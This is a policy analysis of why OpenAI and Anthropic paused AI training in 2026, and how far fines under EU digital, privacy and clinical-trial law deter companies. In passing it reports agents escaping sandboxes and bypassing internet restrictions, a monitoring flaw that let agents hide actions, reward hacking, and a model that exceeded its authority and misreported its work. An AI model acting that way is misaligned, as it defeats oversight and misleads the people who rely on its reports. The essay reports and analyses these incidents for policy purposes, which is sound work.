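State fines of a few million dollars are too small to make a developer give up a two-week head start. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still slowed their own work several times, and OpenAI cancelled a release, though no regulator had fined either company.

### What the companies gave up

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

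| Decision | Length | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks, after the July attack | to secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | until 28 August | to test its safeguards on smaller runs first |
| Anthropic halts higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | several weeks, longer for some environments | Claude had entered real computer systems during tests |
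| OpenAI halts training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | at most 11 days, to 1 October | an agent in training had got past its internet restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | planned October release dropped | the model exceeded its authority and misreported its work |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the company's summer measures. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework.

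The company gave no dollar figure, but wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the two-week pause delayed every later release by two weeks, the loss would be $250 million under the middle estimate. The real loss was probably smaller, since work on customer-facing products continued (Fortune, 2026) and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September. The new monitoring could cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, so each $1 billion of monitored computing would require another $200 million.

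Anthropic reported its own pause after the fact, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The two statements can both be true because Anthropic paused only some of the work.

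On 20 September, during a training run, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network controls and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, later extended the halt to training of its most capable models, and abandoned the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days. That count evidently starts on 20 September, so the wider halt, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, may have lasted as little as six days.

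GPT-6.1 Astra is the costliest case, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not do well enough at staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). If the next comparable release came eight weeks later than planned, OpenAI would lose about $200 million on the low estimate and $1 billion on the middle one. It announced the decision to shelve the model a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have attracted the most attention.

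Meta's case is harder to assess because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had a reason to present the company's caution as sufficient. The news outlet ETV Bharat reported that in mid-September he cited the delay of one of Meta's Muse models over safety and security concerns. He was implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited a law or a fine as a reason in its posts of August and early September, and the press accounts of OpenAI's two later decisions don't mention either as a reason.

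### Why they slowed down

Fear of a fine cannot explain much of why companies delayed or cancelled these releases. For a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, the expected fines in both California and the EU are below even the low estimate of what a two-week delay would cost.

The law may still have had an indirect effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release because its Preparedness Framework required it to. SB 53 had made OpenAI's commitment to follow that framework a legal duty.

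Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI first halted work in July. That was before 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company on 3 August and long before California sued, so neither action caused the first halt. But a company whose agents had just broken into another firm would have expected legal trouble even before the letter.

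The evidence best supports the explanation that companies pause work to protect their own systems. OpenAI stopped the kinds of work in which an agent could escape, let smaller runs continue, and restarted after fixing the weaknesses. During the September pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environment, and they broke out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. In an earlier pilot review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer with such weaknesses risks losing its own models and research, so it would have had reason to stop even if it didn't care about harm to others.

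That motive does not explain the pause of GPT-6.1 Astra, which played no part in the 20 September escape, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent that takes actions its user never approved and then misreports its work is dangerous, but it is also a bad product. A bank, for example, would not want it handling its accounts. Jain described a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions, and customers and safety researchers want much the same thing on that point.

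Investors could have pressed either company to release or to delay. Both were preparing to sell shares in the summer, and a delay might have lowered the price, but another attack might have lowered it more.

Staff pressure and expected regulation are also plausible motives. B360 reported that more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown and that Senator Bernie Sanders urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause. Some members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Trump, however, said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". These motives cannot be separated from a belief in pausing, because the employees who signed letters often also advise on whether to pause, and an executive who believes in a pause will also point out that it pleases lawmakers.

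How a company handles problems that outsiders don't know about is a better test of its conviction. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after it saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps, all taken before the July incidents, are some evidence of conviction, but a model that cheats in training is also less useful to customers, and Anthropic chose which episodes to publish.

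OpenAI's record suggests the opposite, if California is right that the company resumed testing in July despite earlier warnings. In that case, OpenAI continued while the warnings were internal and stopped once its agents had attacked a company that could make the attack public. But the attack was also far more serious than the warnings, so publicity may not be why OpenAI stopped.

### Promises that yield to competition

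Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier AI framework, no longer promises a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, the news site Semafor reported that month. The new policy relies more on published goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic says that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it but calls them "no hard commitments", according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

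Anthropic's promise applies only if it has a significant lead. A typical lead lasts about seven weeks, so the promise will seldom apply if Anthropic counts only leads of several months as significant.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says that a model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and that a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would keep its own protections stricter than the other developer's.

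These conditions make the clause less permissive than it sounds, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The 2025 framework also dropped required safety tests for fine-tuned models (versions adapted with extra training), a change that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may be removed.

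SB 53 can do little about such clauses, because the exception is part of the framework that a developer must follow. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own, and Anthropic could decide that it no longer has enough of a lead to pause. California might be able to fine the first company, but the other two would have followed their own frameworks.

### Calls to slow down together

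In its August post, Anthropic distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from an arrangement covering the whole field. It wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. The word "lawful" matters because an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break competition law.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Zuckerberg was the one prominent executive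 who did not join them.

Nobody committed to a delay of any particular length. The White House accord that followed on 29 September carried no penalties, so each signatory still had to trust the others. At their September summit, though, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, which might eventually help with Chinese rivals that are not subject to American fines.

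### Why a developer might want to be fined

A company can sincerely want to pause and still be right not to pause alone. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause. The table uses invented figures to show what one of them gains or loses compared with neither pausing.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | gains $100 million | loses $200 million |
| Developer carries on | gains $60 million | no change |

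The developer does best to pause if its rival also pauses, because avoiding accidents is worth more to it than the head start. But pausing leaves the developer much worse off if the rival carries on. The developer should therefore pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 83%.

If a law imposes an expected fine of $80 million on any developer that carries on, a developer no longer needs to be as sure that its rival will pause, and a 50% chance is enough. The fine is far smaller than the $200 million a developer loses by pausing alone, but it works by making each company more confident that the other will pause. If the expected fine were $200 million, a developer would pause even if it were sure that its rival would not. A developer that already intends to pause would never pay the fine, so it has good reason to support one.

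This is the strongest argument for penalties that look too small compared with the value of a head start, but California's are too small even for this purpose. With an expected fine of $1 million, a company still needs to be 82.9% confident that its rival will pause, down from 83.3% without the fine. If carrying on while the rival paused were worth $150 million instead of $60 million, no amount of trust would be enough, and only an expected fine above $50 million would keep both companies paused.

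The threat of a fine also has to be credible, but outsiders can hardly detect a pause in training. Anthropic's rivals learned of its summer pause only when the company announced it, after most of the work had resumed. Without inspectors or records of computing use, a developer could claim to have stopped and keep training, and the law would give an honest company no assurance that its rivals had stopped.

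Critics attribute the industry's interest in binding rules to self-interest. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. A safety programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of OpenAI's revenue at its September run rate of $50 billion, but 4% of the revenue of a start-up with $500 million. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that stricter controls could make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. A joint slowdown would also tend to preserve the current ranking, which benefits the companies at the top.

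The pattern of support partly fits this suspicion. Amodei and Altman, who run the leading laboratories, asked for a slowdown, while Zuckerberg, whose company is trying to catch up, saw no need for one. Musk's endorsement does not fit, since xAI is also behind. The state laws do not fit either, since they exempt most start-ups. However, a company just above the revenue threshold pays nearly the same fixed costs as OpenAI.

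Whichever motive is the real one, lawmakers can exempt small developers and set fines as a share of turnover, so that the largest companies have the most to lose. A leading laboratory that wanted assurance about its rivals could accept those terms, but one that mainly wanted to keep newcomers out would gain much less from them.

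## What fines changed under competition, privacy and clinical-trial law

The largest technology companies already face fines set as a share of turnover. The AI Act caps them at 3% for model providers, and other EU laws allow higher fines. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules of conduct for the biggest platforms, allows up to 10% of annual global revenue, or 20% for repeat offenders, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and transparency on online platforms, allows up to 6%, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows up to 4%.

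### How much of the maximum regulators use

The table applies each law's percentage to the company's revenue in the year before the decision. X publishes no accounts, so its row uses an assumed revenue of about $2.7 billion, in line with press reports.

| Company, law and date | Legal maximum | Fine | Share of maximum | Opening to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA, April 2025 | $39.1 billion | €500 million | 1.5% | 13 months |
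| Meta, DMA, April 2025 | $16.5 billion | €200 million | 1.4% | 13 months |
| Google search results, DMA, July 2026 | $40.3 billion | €460 million | 1.3% | 28 months |
| Google app store, DMA, July 2026 | $40.3 billion | €430 million | 1.2% | 28 months |
| X, DSA, December 2025 | perhaps $160 million | €120 million | perhaps 85% | 24 months |
| Meta, GDPR, May 2023 | $4.7 billion | €1.2 billion | 28% | 33 months |

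None of the DMA fines exceeded 1.5% of the maximum. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025* that many observers suspected the Commission kept the 2025 fines low to avoid provoking President Trump. The Commission says it assessed the gravity, duration and recurrence of Google's breaches and found the Google fines proportionate (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

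The European Commission fined X for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The fine looks severe only because X is small. The maximum fine would have been many times higher if the Commission had counted the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which handled the case against Meta for sending European users' data to the United States, had not wanted to impose a fine. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, overruled it and told it to calculate a fine starting from at least 20% of the maximum. As a result, the Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion.

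The maximum fine for Anthropic, projected from its 2026 turnover, is $1.5 billion. A fine at the DMA's usual 1.4% of the maximum would be about $21 million, and one at the 28% in Meta's privacy case would be about $420 million. With the 3% chance of punishment estimated earlier for a badly done evaluation, the expected fines are about $600,000 and $12 million. Only the second exceeds $10 million, the low estimate of what a two-week head start is worth in Europe alone.

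Even the fastest of these cases took 13 months, about eight times as long as a typical lead among AI developers. The Commission moved faster when it told Google what to do instead of punishing it. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data, and it adopted binding measures in July, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google has appealed and asked the court for interim relief. Google's deadlines are January 2027 for search data and July 2027 for Android, so even this route takes at least a year to change a product.

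### How much of the money arrives

A company that appeals an EU competition fine can pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee until the appeals end. The Commission fined Google €4.343 billion in 2018 for restrictions on Android phone makers. The General Court cut the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026 (Xinhua, *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions*, 2026), eleven years after the case opened.

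At a discount rate of 10%, €4.125 billion due in eight years is worth about €1.9 billion today. A company that gives a guarantee also owes interest, which at 3% a year would raise the present cost to about €2.4 billion.

Courts overturn some fines. The General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine over Google's AdSense business, and the Commission has appealed, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*. EU courts have ruled on three big Google competition fines, and two have survived. That is close to the 70% chance of surviving an appeal assumed earlier for an AI case, though three cases is a very small sample. Without the AdSense fine, Google's EU antitrust penalties total €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, according to The Straits Times' *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. That is about eleven days of Alphabet's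 revenue.

Collection under the GDPR is far worse. Ireland's regulator supervises most of the large American platforms because their European headquarters are there. By early 2026 it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or about 0.5%, according to Irish press reports. An Irish court has to confirm each fine before the regulator can collect it, and the big companies have appealed most of the large ones. The low figure mostly reflects delay, since companies that lose their appeals will have to pay. But a manager deciding today whether to break a rule can see that companies have paid very little so far.

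### Why companies changed their products

All three companies fined under the DMA changed what they had been fined for. Meta agreed to let EU users of Facebook and Instagram choose less personalised advertising from January 2026, nine months after its fine, according to Reporter.gr's *Meta*. Apple revised its App Store terms soon after its fine, but the dispute went on until August 2026, when Apple scrapped its fee for each app installation and cut its standard commission on in-app purchases from 30% to 26%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* that the new terms took effect on 1 October.

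Google changed its search results in Europe on 8 September 2026, 47 days after its fine. The Straits Times reports that the new page shows one specialised search service, such as a hotel comparison site, at the top and two more below it. Under those is a row of individual hotels or airlines, from which Google removed real-time prices. The redesign covers hotels, flights, transport and products across the European Economic Area (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*). Google says the redesign makes search worse and favours intermediaries over local businesses.

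The fines probably explain little of this. Google had started testing changes before the decision, during talks with the Commission, and it had 60 days to comply before it risked penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day. For Alphabet the maximum is about $55 million a day, so less than three weeks of defiance could have cost more than both July fines together. A company can treat a single fine as the price of past conduct, but a daily penalty keeps growing until the company complies. The AI Act's daily penalties clearly cover chatbots but not the models inside them.

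The Google search case also shows that a large fine may achieve little by itself. The Commission opened its case over Google's favouring of its own services in 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017. Nine years later it fined Google under the new law for the same kind of conduct (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). Google had redesigned its results in the meantime, but not enough to satisfy the Commission.

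Meta agreed to change its reporting tools without being fined. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content. Meta has since promised to let users do so in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and the Commission will close that case once it does, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Redesigning a form costs Meta almost nothing, whereas the maximum fine would have been around $12 billion. The threat of a fine may work less well on a developer that expects to lose $250 million by waiting two weeks.

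The €1.2 billion privacy fine hardly changed Meta's conduct. It came with an order to stop the data transfers within months, but in July 2023 the EU and the United States put in place a new legal framework for such transfers, and Meta continued them.

### The clinical-trial law whose fine nobody has paid

California's SB 53 has more in common with a 2007 US law on medical research. That law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, normally within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $10,000. If the results are still missing 30 days after a formal notice, it can add up to $10,000 for each further day. Inflation adjustments have since raised both amounts. The 30 days amount to a right to cure, which business groups sought in SB 53 but did not get.

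Three cohort studies, which follow a defined group of trials to see which of them reported, measured compliance:

| Study | Trials | Reported within a year | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle, Hurley and Smyth, *BMJ*, 2012 | 738 completed in 2009 | 22% | – |
| Anderson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2015 | 13,327 that ended between 2008 and 2012 | 13% | 38% |
| DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020 | 4,209 due between March 2018 and September 2019 | 41% | 64% |

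The 2015 figure overstates the violations. Sponsors may lawfully delay reporting results if the product has not yet been approved, and a manual check by Anderson and colleagues suggested that this or another exemption covered nearly half of the industry trials. DeVito and colleagues avoided most of that problem because a 2017 rule clarified who had to report and their sample included only trials already due. Even so, most trials missed the deadline, and compliance did not improve during the study.

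These violations were easy to detect, because the register is public and researchers run a website that names the late sponsors, but officials rarely acted. By April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, the FDA had sent just over 40 preliminary warning letters. The 2020 study alone found about 1,500 trials with no results at all, or roughly 38 for every letter, although the periods differ. The agency issued its first formal notice that month, to Acceleron Pharma. It has sent only a handful since, and by 2025 it had not imposed any fines.

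The FDA said, though, that most recipients of its preliminary warning letters posted their results before it had to take any formal step. Sending a letter takes a regulator little effort, so the low compliance seems to be due more to the small number of letters than to the size of the fine. Similarly, every company answered the European AI Office's first requests for information.

Compliance also depended on the sponsor. In the 2020 study, the odds that a company reported on time were about three times those of a university or other sponsor outside industry and government. The odds for sponsors with many trials were nearly twelve times those for the smallest. Big organisations have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines. This pattern is encouraging for AI laws, which mostly bind a few very large companies.

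Goldacre and colleagues (2018), in the *BMJ*, looked at 7,274 trials whose results were due on the EU's register. The rules at the time carried no fine. Half of the trials had reported, including 68% of the commercial trials and 11% of the others. The deadlines and trials differ from those in the US, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the American fine, which officials never used, seems to have made little difference.

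### Inspections compared with larger sanctions

Studies of factories, mines and polluters give a better idea of whether to spend money on finding violations or to raise the fine. The largest review is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a Campbell Collaboration systematic review by the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues. It combined studies of new laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory measures such as inspections. Laws and sanctions on their own had little reliable effect on companies. Regulatory measures did somewhat better, and combinations of several measures worked best.

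The best single study is Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Science*, which relied on California's workplace safety agency choosing some of its inspections at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell about 9% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell about 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs.

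Fines may still be necessary. A review of workplace safety enforcement by Tompa and colleagues (2016), in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to penalties, but no strong evidence that they have much effect otherwise. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly as much of the improvement came from the other mills as from the mill that was fined, which suggests that the others had learned that the regulator was prepared to impose fines.

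Those mills faced modest fines by the standards of the EU's digital laws. They evidently feared the higher chance of being fined next. Likewise, a first fine on an AI developer might raise its rivals' estimate of their own risk more than a higher legal maximum would.

This research has serious weaknesses. Most of the studies are observational, and regulators tend to visit the worst sites, so inspected companies can look bad because they were already bad, or seem to improve because a terrible year is usually followed by a more normal one. Many studies count the violations that inspectors find, so more inspections can produce more recorded violations even while conduct improves. Injury figures come from employers, who may report less after a visit. The randomised Californian study avoids the selection problem but covers only high-risk industries in one state. Few of the studies involve fines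 above a small share of revenue, so they can't show that a billion-dollar fine would fail to deter.

### Meta's settlement with the American states

The largest sum in any of these cases came from general law. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement with 47 American states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which had claimed that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and misled the public about the risks. Hong (2026), in *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, calculates that the deal is more than twelve times the size of the next-largest privacy settlement by a big technology company in the past four years.

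Meta committed to a little over $12 billion, and the total rises towards the $17.1 billion ceiling only if other social media companies settle related claims, according to CalMatters. Meta pays over ten years. Assuming equal yearly instalments and a 10% annual discount rate, the ceiling is worth about $10.5 billion today and the committed part about $7.4 billion. Each instalment at the ceiling would be $1.7 billion, or about three days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The deal still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it, and Meta accepted no liability.

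The suit relied partly on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a specialised law on data from children under 13. It also used state consumer law, including California's False Advertising Law and the same Unfair Competition Law that California is now using against OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). By 2025, the largest penalty under the children's privacy law was the $275 million that the maker of the video game Fortnite agreed to pay in 2022. Meta's settlement is more than 40 times that, even without the conditional part. Nobody has divided the money between the laws, but consumer law probably accounts for most of it, because it applied to every misleading statement and every state.

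The states had leverage because they counted violations by user. Four of them were seeking roughly $200 billion at trial, according to DT Next's *Meta agrees to settle claims that it harmed young users*. Pathway's *Meta agrees to huge settlement in California court case* (2026) reports that Meta put their demand at $1.4 trillion. Penalties of that size could have ruined the company, so it had good reason to settle for a twelfth of the lower figure. New Mexico, which went to trial alone, won nearly $1 billion, and Texas settled separately for $1 billion. Florida stayed out, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", according to Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*.

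The changes Meta has to make may matter more than the money. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10pm to 7am. An independent auditor with broad access will report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta has to start within months, although the states began investigating in 2021 and sued in 2023.

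### How far the parallels hold for AI testing

The EU's digital laws are the best guide to the size and speed of AI fines, because the same Commission would impose them under the same kind of cap. But they are a poor guide to what the fines would change, because violations of those laws are easier to see and still worth correcting years later. Anyone can see which services Google's search page lists first, and a corrected page still helps its rivals. Outsiders cannot see that a developer skipped a test, and an order to run it 13 months after release would usually come after most customers had stopped using the model.

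Clinical-trial reporting is closest to the paperwork in the AI laws, such as publishing a framework or a summary of training data. For these duties, a regulator that wrote promptly to every late company could expect most of them to comply, even with a small maximum fine. The parallel is weaker for the tests themselves. The register lists every trial and the date its results are due, so a missing result is easier to spot than a careless safety test. Doctors can also still use a late trial result, but a safety test finished after release does not protect anyone who used the model in the meantime.

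Factory inspectors can see an unguarded machine, and it will probably still be there on their next visit. The closest equivalents for AI are Illinois's yearly audits and the Commission's power to evaluate a model itself. Both would examine something that changes faster than a factory, so they would have to take place around each release to have a similar effect. The mills' reaction to each other's fines is probably a better guide to AI, since there are few leading developers and they follow each other closely.

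In their case against Meta, the states could point to millions of young users, years of alleged harm and internal documents that had reached the newspapers. A state has none of these when a developer skips a test and no accident follows. The Hugging Face attack is closer to the Meta case, though California will find it harder to identify customers who were misled.

One clause in that settlement does suit the AI race. It tightens Meta's limits only when its rivals accept similar ones, so Meta can agree to the stricter version without losing teenagers to TikTok. A settlement with an AI developer could likewise require two weeks of outside testing before each release, rising to four once its main competitors had signed similar settlements.
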